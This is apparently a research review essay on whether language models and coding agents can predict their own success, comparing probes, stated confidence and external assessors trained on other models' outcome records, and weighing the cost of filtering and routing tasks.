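The system and the external predictor are each right 80% of the time, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that the system has private information. But they have different information, so combining their forecasts helps. They agree on 680 questions and are right on 640 of those, or 94%. On the other 320 questions, each is right half the time. Using a probability of 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree gives a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for relying on either forecaster alone.

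Ashuach and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contain information about the model's own success that another model's hidden states lack. They trained probes to predict a target model's success from hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer. The hidden states came from either the target model or another model, but the labels always recorded the target model's results. Three sets of questions tested factual recall and two tested mathematics.

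On the full sets, probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on other models' states. Gemma's success on factual questions was an exception, which its own states predicted better. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so Gemma's advantage could have come from richer information about the questions.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual recall, the probe on a model's own states beat the best outside probe by about 5% in all nine combinations of model and question set, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

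The 5% is a share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. If the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50, closing 5% of the gap raises it to only 0.525. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the nine gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven were statistically significant.

The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the probed layers, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues link it to memory retrieval, since the facts a model has stored depend on its own training, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

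In another experiment that supports this explanation, they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question, which can vary from model to model.

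### Limits of the disagreement test

In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose a coin toss replaces the system's private signal. The coin would be right on about 100 of the 200 disagreements, while the outsider is right on none. The outsider does badly there only because the researcher selected the questions on which the outsider's own results are misleading.

A gap on the disagreements is therefore evidence that at least one of the two models has information specific to itself, but that model needn't be the one whose success is being forecast. A more informative test is whether the probe on the system's own states does better than chance. The published gains imply that these probes averaged AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements. Even at the best single layer, the range was only about 0.53 to 0.59.

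Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the disagreements are simply harder questions. They argue that harder questions should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But their selection of questions could have produced this difference, because it works against any probe that tracks the outside model's own success.

They also trained the probes on all the questions and tested them on the disagreements. Training only on disagreements would have made the task trivial for an outside probe, because the system fails on every disagreement where the outside model succeeds. But a probe trained on all the questions learns to treat the outside model's success as a sign that the system will succeed too, which is right on most questions and wrong on every disagreement. Neither way of training gives a neutral measure of how much private information the system has.

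A team also cannot restrict its forecasts to disagreements, because it would need to know whether the system succeeded to identify them. On an ordinary mix of questions, the measured advantage of using a model's own states was close to zero.

Combining internal and outside information may still be useful. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question, which checking its answers for agreement therefore misses. Different models rarely share these errors. Combining a probe on the first model's hidden states with a probe on a second model's hidden states substantially improved detection, even when the second model had only 3 billion parameters. Both probes worked from the finished answer, so some of the gain may have come from information about the correct answer in the second model's hidden states.

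The main models in the disagreement test had 7 to 9 billion parameters. In an additional test, Qwen3-32B had a small but significant advantage on two of the three factual sets and none on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, which mixes recall of facts such as function names with reasoning about a particular program. Their results therefore don't show whether a coding agent has privileged knowledge about its chances of fixing a bug.

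### Encoding and reporting

A model may be unable to report information about its success even when a probe can find that information in its hidden states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes this point about research that locates belief states inside models without establishing whether the models can use them in their behaviour. This matters to people who rent a model without access to its hidden states and can only ask it for a percentage chance of success.

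Experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest that without training on graded answers, a model may report much less than it could. The AUROC of Llama3-70B's P(True) on its own MMLU answers was only 0.584 before this training and 0.788 after it. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning new facts about its record, such as which subjects it is weak in, so the gain doesn't measure how much the model already encoded.

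A probe trained on correctness may also pick up the model's opinion of its answer, which the model could have reported itself. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from each of four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong answers, then took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct.

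The useful test cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, because a probe that detects correctness should score the right answers higher. Lu built a probe from the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, using either maths problems or questions about film actors, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87 for that ranking.

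When correctness and the model's opinion conflicted, the probe's output matched the opinion. Lu used only cases in which the model was confident in its judgement, and took the hidden states after the answer. The result therefore doesn't directly explain the probes of Ashuach and colleagues, which used only hidden states from the question.

In experiments on introspection, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024, *Looking Inward*) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a different model trained to predict that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reply that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

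Even if a model can predict its own answers better than outsiders can, that is not enough to forecast whether those answers will be right. A model asked for the capital of Australia could correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" and still give itself a 95% chance of being right, although the capital is Canberra.

Without special training, models may also fail to report what they encode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models made judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The researchers compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

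*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested stated forecasts from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one part, models saw the exact test questions and forecast their own success rates in different subjects. These forecasts had an average correlation of 0.43 with the model's actual rates. The average of the other models' forecasts about themselves predicted those rates better, with a correlation of 0.62.

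Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore add little to a forecast for a whole subject. It could add more to forecasts for single questions, where two models' results differ 20% to 25% of the time.

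## What outcome records of other systems add

If most of what decides a model's success is common to many models, as Blandfort and Pawar's estimate suggests, other models' results should help to forecast that model's success. Zhou and colleagues rely on this in their second premise. They argue that a system has access only to its own training data, while an external predictor can also learn from other systems' results.

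### What a system may lack

A coding agent forecasting whether it will fix a bug may lack its own outcome record, other agents' records, or facts about the bug that aren't in its input.

An agent's weights don't change when it fails a task. If it has failed to fix 20 database bugs in a row, it will forecast its success on the next one as if those failures had never happened, unless someone trains it on the results or puts them in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with human forecasters, who improve by writing down their predictions and looking for systematic errors. They add that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is a poor substitute because it doesn't always show how well the earlier answers turned out.

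Other agents' records help because the same bugs tend to be hard for all of them. Suppose half of a team's bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that any given agent will fix them, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If nobody can tell them apart, the forecast for every bug is 50%. If another agent has tried one of the bugs and failed, the chance that this bug is hard rises to 80%, and the forecast falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If three other agents in total have failed independently, it falls to 21%.

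But usually no other agent has tried to fix a new bug, so the records help only if a forecaster can learn from earlier bugs what makes a bug hard. Most of the experiments below test this more difficult kind of forecast, because the researchers kept the test questions out of every model's training record.

Some relevant facts appear in neither the outcome records of other systems nor the agent's input. Ge and colleagues note that the tests for a coding task often check parts of the code that the task description doesn't mention. Their predictor can use those tests, but a developer with an unsolved bug usually doesn't have such tests.

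A prompt can include part of either kind of record. It can also include the hidden tests, but only in a separate forecasting session, because an agent that sees the tests while fixing the bug has an easier task than the one it was meant to forecast.

### Records in the prompt

Barkan and colleagues gave models a simple record of their results on earlier contracts. Some models became more selective, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 got no better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to succeed.

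Xiao and colleagues supplied more useful records. For each new answer, they showed the forecaster five graded answers to similar questions. They tried this on MMLU and TriviaQA with two forecasters and two target models.

| Forecaster | Questions | Target model | AUROC without record | AUROC with record | ECE without record | ECE with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.160 | 0.166 |
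| | MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.738 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| | TriviaQA | Llama3.1-8B | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| | TriviaQA | Gemma3-27B | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.161 | 0.103 |
| | MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.166 | 0.119 |
| | TriviaQA | Llama3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.151 | 0.109 |
| | TriviaQA | Gemma3-27B | 0.747 | 0.785 | 0.154 | 0.128 |

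The larger forecaster improved in every case. Xiao and colleagues suggest, based on the MMLU results, that a forecaster needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. On TriviaQA, however, the smaller forecaster benefited too. Its AUROC rose more than the larger one's, though its ECE fell less. Every ECE stayed above 0.10 even with the record. Five examples can show that a model is weak at a certain kind of question but are too few to establish a success rate.

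All five examples came from the target model's own record, and an outside model made the forecasts. The experiment therefore shows how much the target's record helps a forecaster that otherwise lacks it, not how much a base system would gain from other systems' records.

### Training on the records of eight models

A predictor can be trained on the whole record of outcomes rather than the few examples that fit in a prompt. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded MMLU answers from each of eight models to make a single predictor for all eight, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model. They tested it on about 3,500 other questions. It takes the finished answer as input, so it makes its forecast after the run.

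The predictor was better than Llama3-70B's own P(True) at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, even though Llama3-70B is a much larger model. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for P(True). An ECE of 0.200 is close to Llama3-70B's failure rate of about a fifth, as one would expect from a model that assigns nearly full confidence to every answer.

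In this comparison, the better forecaster had trained on graded answers, was a different model, and had seen other models' records. Two other results from the same paper help separate the effects of these three differences.

| Forecaster of Llama3-70B's success | Graded answers used in training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | None | 0.584 | 0.200 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own | 0.788 | 0.029 |
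| Qwen3-8B | Llama3-70B's | 0.803 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | Eight models' | 0.849 | 0.025 |

AUROC rises by 0.265 in total. Training Llama3-70B on its own record accounts for 0.204 of that gain and for almost all of the improvement in calibration. Switching to an outside forecaster adds 0.015, and including the other seven models' records adds 0.046. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute the whole gain to the external predictor, although more than three quarters of it comes from training on graded answers, which the system itself could also have had.

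Other models' records contribute less, but adding them improved AUROC for all eight targets. The average rose from 0.825 for a predictor trained on one model's record to 0.866 for the pooled predictor. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.024. The extra records helped the predictor tell successes from failures, but a single record was already enough for calibration.

Part of the gain came from longer training. The pooled predictor made one pass through eight records, so it trained on eight times as many examples as each single-record predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the gap in AUROC for answers from Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018 (0.912 for the pooled predictor and 0.894 for the single-record one).

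The pooled predictor also seems to learn mostly about questions and answers in general, and less about particular models. Xiao and colleagues trained a version on only the question, the chosen option and the model's name. Removing the name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of a predictor trained on the target's record alone.

Pooling records also improved predictions made before the run. Given only the question, a predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's record predicted that model's success with an AUROC of 0.735, and one trained on pooled records reached 0.781. Neither could check the answer, so this is a gain for an assessor in the strict sense. On Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, the predictors could see the answers, and pooling six models' records raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.891 for one model and from 0.901 to 0.929 for another.

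A gain of 0.046 in AUROC can matter a good deal to a user who tolerates few errors. Such a user might rank Llama3-70B's answers by forecast and accept them from the top until 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Xiao and colleagues report that the pooled predictor then allows 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own untrained confidence, and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on a single record. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the user could accept about 1,050 more of the 3,500 answers than with the untrained confidence, and about 380 more than with the single-record predictor.

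The cleanest test of the premise uses Qwen3-8B as both forecaster and target. A copy trained on Qwen3-8B's own record forecast Qwen3-8B's success with an AUROC of 0.835. A copy trained on all eight records, including Qwen3-8B's, reached 0.867, and the ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.021. Both forecasters started from the weights of the model they judged, so this is close to comparing self-estimation with and without other systems' records. The forecaster didn't need to be an outsider to benefit from those records.

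### A new system with few results

Other systems' records should be most useful for a new system with hardly any record of its own. Xiao and colleagues tested the pooled predictor on two models whose data had not been used to train it.

| Target model | Forecaster | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True), untrained | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| | Predictor trained on its record | 0.853 | 0.026 |
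| | Pooled predictor, no results from this model | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own P(True), untrained | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| | Predictor trained on its record | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| | Pooled predictor, no results from this model | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The pooled predictor was trained without any results from Qwen3-32B or Llama3-70B, yet it ranked their answers at least as well as a predictor trained on about 10,000 of them. This was partly because it saw the finished answers and could judge whether they looked right. The size of its advantage over self-estimation depended on the target model. Qwen3-32B's untrained P(True) trailed it by 0.016 in AUROC, while Llama3-70B's trailed it by 0.265.

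*100 instances is all you need* addresses the same problem before the run, when there is no answer to judge. It describes each model by which of 100 reference questions the model gets right. An assessor trained on many older models uses those 100 results, along with either an embedding of the new question or its similarity to the reference questions, to predict whether a model will answer correctly. To make forecasts for a new model, a user only has to test it on the 100 reference questions.

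The study tested this on two collections, one with 4,285 questions and results from 30 models made by several companies, and the other with 37,529 reasoning questions and results from 14 OpenAI models. The assessor had to forecast for models unlike those it had learned from. In the OpenAI collection, for instance, it learned from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and forecast for four versions of GPT-4.

On familiar kinds of question, an assessor that used the new model's full record always beat the shared assessor, but usually only slightly. The full record was far larger, with about 26,000 graded answers in the OpenAI collection and 3,000 in the other. The shared assessor nearly always matched or beat assessors that used only the new model's 100 results or only the older models' records, so both sources contributed something. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate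 methods, which makes the approach easy to copy.

The findings are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues. Forecasts become slightly less accurate when other systems' records replace most of a system's own, and slightly more accurate when they are added to its full record.

### External predictors without other systems' records

An external predictor can learn from a single system's results. *PredictaBoard* trains each assessor on the results of one language model. The benchmark combines 41 models, four ways of turning a question into numbers and three standard classifiers, for a total of 492 model-assessor pairs. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 academic questions, and each assessor's only input was the question.

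Most of these assessors did little better than chance, with AUROCs around 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. The best assessors scored about 0.15 on a scale where always forecasting the model's average accuracy scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

The benchmark also measures the share of questions for which a user can accept the model's answer while keeping the error rate below a limit. At a 20% limit, the best pairs did well, partly because the most accurate model already answered 75% of questions correctly. The share dropped sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%.

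Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. An assessor that never rejected a right answer would have to reject 63 of the 250 wrong ones to bring the error rate among the remaining answers below 20%, and 211 to bring it below 5%.

The errors of one assessor for GPT-4o suggest that such predictors learn which kinds of question tend to be hard. Among the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the assessor gave the lowest chances of success, between 35% and 39%, to long questions about law. Among those GPT-4o got wrong, the assessor was most confident of success on short questions, many of which looked easy. Treating long legal questions as hard is sensible, but it is little help in predicting which of them the model will get wrong.

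*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives its assessors more meaningful inputs. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a character mistakenly thinks her marble is might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th score measures how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, a random forest trained on that model's own results uses the 19 scores to predict success.

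The 2025 preprint of the paper published in 2026 reports an average AUROC of 0.84 and an average ECE of 0.01. These assessors did well without any other system's results. They used a better description of the question the base system could already read, and a record of how that system had performed on such demands. The rating model worked from the question, so it gave the assessors no hidden facts about the task.

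The gap between 0.84 and PredictaBoard's 0.7 doesn't measure how much better the ratings are, because AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. The 16,108 questions in *General Scales* came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and some tasks are much easier than others. In the earlier example, an agent fixed 90% of bugs in well-tested code and 30% of an equal number of other bugs. A forecaster who knew only which group each bug belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.81, even though they couldn't tell which bugs within a group were more likely to be fixed. This kind of knowledge helps more on a mixed set of tasks than on a single benchmark.

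The assessors tested on the same 16,108 questions offer a fairer comparison. A random forest that used averaged word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.81. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the question text matched the demand ratings' AUROC of 0.84 but had a higher ECE, at 0.04. So on familiar tasks, the ratings improved calibration more than ranking.

### Item response predictors for coding agents

Ge and colleagues pool the results of many coding agents on four benchmarks. Their item response formula compares an agent's ability with a task's difficulty, and they test it on several kinds of missing data.

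For new tasks, the agent's ability was known from other tasks in the same benchmark, and the predictor had to estimate each task's difficulty from its features. The predictor significantly beat the baseline on all four benchmarks whether it used embeddings, a language model's ratings or both, and it did slightly better with both.

The baseline was each agent's average success rate. This is a sensible choice because a forecaster can achieve an AUROC well above 0.5 across many agents just by identifying which ones are strong. Beating the baseline requires some information about the tasks.

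The predictor's training data included each new agent's language model and scaffold, but never the two together. Other agents had already tried the tasks, as in the earlier case where three agents had failed at the same bug. The baseline was the other agents' average success rate on each task.

To test forecasts on new benchmarks, Ge and colleagues trained their predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, holding out SWE-bench Pro in one test and GSO in another. In GSO, an agent has to make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. They report useful forecasts both for new combinations of model and scaffold and for benchmarks left out of training.

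The method can't forecast for an agent whose language model or scaffold is missing from the records, because it has no ability value for the missing part. It also excludes agents that combine several language models or don't disclose which one they use. A team that rents a commercial agent could easily run into either problem, but it could still ask the agent for its own estimate.

### Unfamiliar kinds of task

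An outcome record describes past tasks, so its value depends on how closely new tasks resemble them. *General Scales* measured this by leaving whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the training data. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks: AUROC | Familiar tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC | New benchmarks: ECE |
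|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, question text | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The ratings and the fine-tuned model had ranked familiar questions equally well, but the ratings stayed more accurate on new benchmarks. Predictions from the embeddings fell to chance overall and to 0.40 for GPT-4o, which means they tended to rank its failures above its successes. An assessor can learn that questions with certain words are easy because they came from an easy benchmark, but the same words may appear in a hard one.

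The demand ratings held up better for some models than for others. Their AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The paper attributes this to gaps in the training data, which lacked many combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper didn't test them by adding such questions.

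The other assessors also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of question. *100 instances is all you need* held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, and found that no method was consistently best and performance was generally low. On some kinds, even an assessor trained on the new model's full record did poorly, and at least one shared assessor had an AUROC below 0.4. The embeddings that worked best on familiar questions often did worse than simpler ones on unfamiliar questions. PredictaBoard's assessors also got worse, particularly in calibration, when they moved from MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

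Xiao and colleagues found a milder failure when they applied their pooled predictor, trained on MMLU, to TriviaQA. It separated correct from incorrect answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (AUROC 0.896 vs. 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 vs. 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

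The predictor could still rank the answers, probably because it could read them and use its own knowledge of the facts. An assessor that sees only the question has less information. If the assessor's ranking has fallen to chance, recalibration can't restore it.

Self-estimates have this weakness too, since both RLCR and P(IK) were less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. But the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA kept nearly all its ability to rank answers on other datasets, while the separate classifier lost about half of its advantage over chance. The evidence therefore doesn't show that external predictors are generally better on unfamiliar tasks.

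### Labels and updates

Training on graded outcomes doesn't by itself make a predictor calibrated. Xiao and colleagues' predictor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.146 when they updated its weights after every example, but 0.025 when they averaged over 16 examples before each update. The badly calibrated version was slightly more accurate in its yes-or-no forecasts (81.0% against 79.2%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen it.

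Recalibration can also make predictors worse if they are already well calibrated. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling increased the average ECE of such predictors by about 0.013. The team should test the formula on outcomes it didn't use for fitting.

The labels can be hard to get. A trivia answer is easy to grade, but collecting a coding agent's record requires running the agent and checking each fix. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, and those tasks already have tests. A team's own bugs may have no tests, in which case a developer has to grade the fixes.

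A record also goes out of date. *100 instances is all you need* points out that providers retire old versions of their models, which forces developers to move to new ones. The record then describes a system the developers no longer use.

Suppose an update raises the agent's success rate on bugs outside well-tested code from 30% to 80%. A predictor fitted to the old record would still forecast 30%. The developer, whose threshold is two thirds, would keep fixing these bugs by hand and miss an average saving of 0.6 hours per bug (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 3). The error could last indefinitely, because if the agent never attempts these bugs, there are no new results to correct the forecast. The developer can avoid this by giving the agent a few bugs whose forecasts fall below the threshold, especially after an update.

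A system's self-estimate comes from the version that is running, so it might reflect changes from the previous version. Any recalibration formula fitted to the old version's estimates would still need checking.

The best evidence on changed systems comes from tests on new models. On familiar kinds of question, a shared assessor trained on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did almost as well on GPT-4 as one trained on GPT-4's full record, but it needed 100 fresh results to do so. The pooled predictor of Xiao and colleagues needed no fresh results, but it had to see the answers. These tests compare models at one point in time, so they don't measure how quickly a predictor loses accuracy as a provider updates a product or as users bring it different tasks.

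### Whether the premise is about self-estimation

The premise is true of any forecaster without outcome records. A second language model that judges an agent's fix usually has no record of the agent's past failures, and being external doesn't help it. The assessors in PredictaBoard and *General Scales* are also external, but they don't use results from other systems.

A system can also use outcome records to forecast its own success. Llama3-70B gained most of the available improvement by training on its own results, and Qwen3-8B got better at forecasting its own success by training on seven other models' results as well as its own. PredictaBoard claims that external predictors detect patterns in a system's failures that the system's own uncertainty estimates miss, but its experiments included no self-estimates, so they provide no evidence for that comparison.

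An agent usually lacks the outcome records that an external predictor is normally built from. A company that rents out an agent rarely gives it a customer's records, and the customer can't retrain it. For such a customer, the most practical way to use these records is to train a small external model, which can also take the agent's stated confidence as an input.

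## The cost of running the system to get its forecast

If an agent states its confidence only after finishing a fix, a predictor that uses that confidence can't make a forecast until the team has paid for the run. The third premise of Zhou and colleagues is that someone has to run the system on each task to obtain its estimate. A self-estimate read from the output can stop a user from relying on a wrong answer, but it comes too late to avoid the cost of running the system on tasks it should not have attempted.

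### What an external filter saves

Let b be the price of a run and a the price of a forecast from an external filter, which rejects a share r of the incoming tasks. The team pays for a forecast on every task but for a run only on the tasks that the filter lets through. The average cost per incoming task is

a + (1 − r)b

Suppose a forecast costs a, a run costs b, and the filter rejects a fraction r of the tasks. Without the filter, each task costs b. The filter saves an average of rb − a per task, so it saves money only when rb exceeds a. If a forecast costs 1% of a run, the filter has to reject more than 1% of the tasks.

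A perfect filter rejects exactly the tasks that the system would fail, so filtering can save less when the system is accurate. Suppose an external predictor with 8 billion parameters reads each MMLU question before Qwen2.5-72B answers it. Lugoloobi and colleagues list prices of $0.20 per million tokens for a model of the predictor's size and $0.90 for the larger model. If a question has 150 tokens and an answer has 198, the average length in the MMLU experiments of Xiao and colleagues, a forecast costs about 10% as much as a run. Qwen2.5-72B gets 16.5% of the questions wrong, so a perfect filter would cut the total cost by about 7% after paying for the forecasts.

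### Rejecting GPT-3's failures in advance

The 2022 study of GPT-3 on data wrangling is a more favourable case, because GPT-3 failed often and the assessor took little compute to run. Zhou and colleagues had the assessor reject every task on which it gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success.

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Let through | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
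| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

GPT-3's accuracy on all the tasks was 55.2%. The assessor rejected 46% of the failures and about 1.6% of the correct answers, or 21.5% of all the tasks. GPT-3's accuracy on the rest was 69.2%. GPT-3's own confidence had a better Brier score than the assessor, but using it would have required all 24,825 runs.

The assessor needs about 1,450 simple comparisons per forecast, which is negligible next to a pass through billions of parameters. Even if a forecast took 1% of the compute of a run, the filter would save 20.5% of a run's compute per task. The real saving was probably smaller, because the test set mixed four sizes of GPT-3. The small models failed more often and needed less compute, so the rejected runs probably used less compute than average.

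The filter also has a fixed cost, because someone has to run the system on the tasks that the filter learns from. With 1,000 of these labelled runs and a cost of 0.01b per forecast, its savings cover this fixed cost after 1,000 / 0.205, or about 4,900 tasks.

If each of the 194,000 results that the assessor learned from is counted as a full run, the assessor would need to be used on almost 950,000 tasks to save as much computation as those runs used. But the results came from earlier evaluations of 26 models, many of them very small. A team can also train a filter on tasks that it needed to run anyway, so that the only extra work is grading the answers.

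The calculation so far leaves out the correct answers that the filter throws away, which make up 0.91% of all tasks. If a correct answer is worth v, the net saving per task is 0.205b − 0.0091v. The filter is worth using only if v is less than about 22.5 times the price of a run.

In 2022, the largest GPT-3 model cost 6 cents per 750 words, so a request of 125 words cost 1 cent. Suppose a person paid $30 an hour reformats each rejected item by hand. If this takes 20 seconds, a correct answer from GPT-3 is worth about 17 cents and the filter saves money. If it takes 30 seconds, a correct answer is worth 25 cents and the filter loses money. Wrong answers also take time to find and correct, and including that time would favour the filter.

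Miscalibration can make a filter reject too many tasks. If a correct answer is worth 100 times the cost of a run, a user should attempt only tasks with more than a 1% chance of success. The assessor gave each rejected task less than a 1% chance, but 4.2% of them would have succeeded. Attempting them would therefore have produced, on average, 4.2 times as much value as it cost.

### When a self-estimate is cheap

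A system can forecast its own success from the prompt alone, either by stating a percentage or through a probe. It still has to read the prompt, so the compute saved depends on how much of the run's compute goes to writing the answer.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, costs $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written in the price list of Lugoloobi and colleagues. If the model reads a 200-token maths problem and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, reading accounts for about 1% of the cost. Forecasting failure after the model has read the problem, but before it starts writing, therefore avoids nearly the whole cost of a failed run. If the model reads a 1,000-token prompt full of examples and writes a five-token date, reading accounts for 98% of the cost, so a forecast made after it has read the prompt saves almost nothing.

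A self-estimate after the run is also cheap if the user needed the run anyway. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) calculates confidence from the answer's token probabilities, which come with the answer at no extra charge. The cost of running the system to get its forecast matters only when a forecast could have prevented the run.

Other self-estimates also add costs. Measuring agreement among five answers requires running the system five times. Xiao and colleagues put graded examples in the prompt, which makes it about five times as long. Telling a coding agent's reviewer to look for bugs more than doubled the price of a review.

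A reasoning model may solve the problem while estimating its chances of success, in which case the estimate takes about as much compute as the answer. Turning reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did, avoids this extra compute, but the forecast then can't reflect anything the model would discover by reasoning.

Probes on the prompt have the same limitation. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probes' average AUROC on three sets of maths problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning. Most of this fall came from AIME 2025, a set of only 30 competition problems. At high reasoning the model failed two of them, too few to measure reliably how well the probes rank problems. On the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. On 2,975 problems from another school competition, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. More reasoning can therefore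 make success harder to predict in advance, but doesn't always.

### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a simple probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states separately for questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong, then drew a line between the two averages. The score for a new question is the position of its hidden state along that line.

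They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on TriviaQA and five other question sets. For comparison, they trained assessors on question embeddings and asked the models to give their confidence as a percentage before answering. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Stated percentage | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
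| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor did slightly better on the kind of question it had trained on, while the probe did better on most other kinds. Stated percentages were usually the weakest predictor, though Llama 3.3 70B's did better than its probe on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84). None of the methods was much use on GSM8K.

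Probes can forecast success on maths word problems, despite the failure on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on graded GSM8K answers from several other models and reached AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78. A team would therefore benefit from collecting labels for the kind of task it wants to filter.

The probe also needs few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 graded questions, and with 2,560 they did as well as with the full training set of 48,540. If a filter trained on 160 runs saved as much per task as the one for GPT-3, its savings would cover those runs after about 780 tasks. But the team would need some graded outcomes to convert the probe's raw score into a probability before comparing it with a threshold such as two thirds.

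### Choosing a model in advance

If a model is forecast to fail at a task, another model may still be able to do it. Routing means choosing a model for each task before any model answers.

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chooses among five options: two small maths-capable models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning levels. A probe for each option forecasts its chance of success, p. The router picks the option with the highest value of

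p − λc

where c is the option's average cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.1, an option with an 80% chance and a cost of 0.2 scores 0.78, which beats one with an 85% chance and a cost of 1 (0.75).

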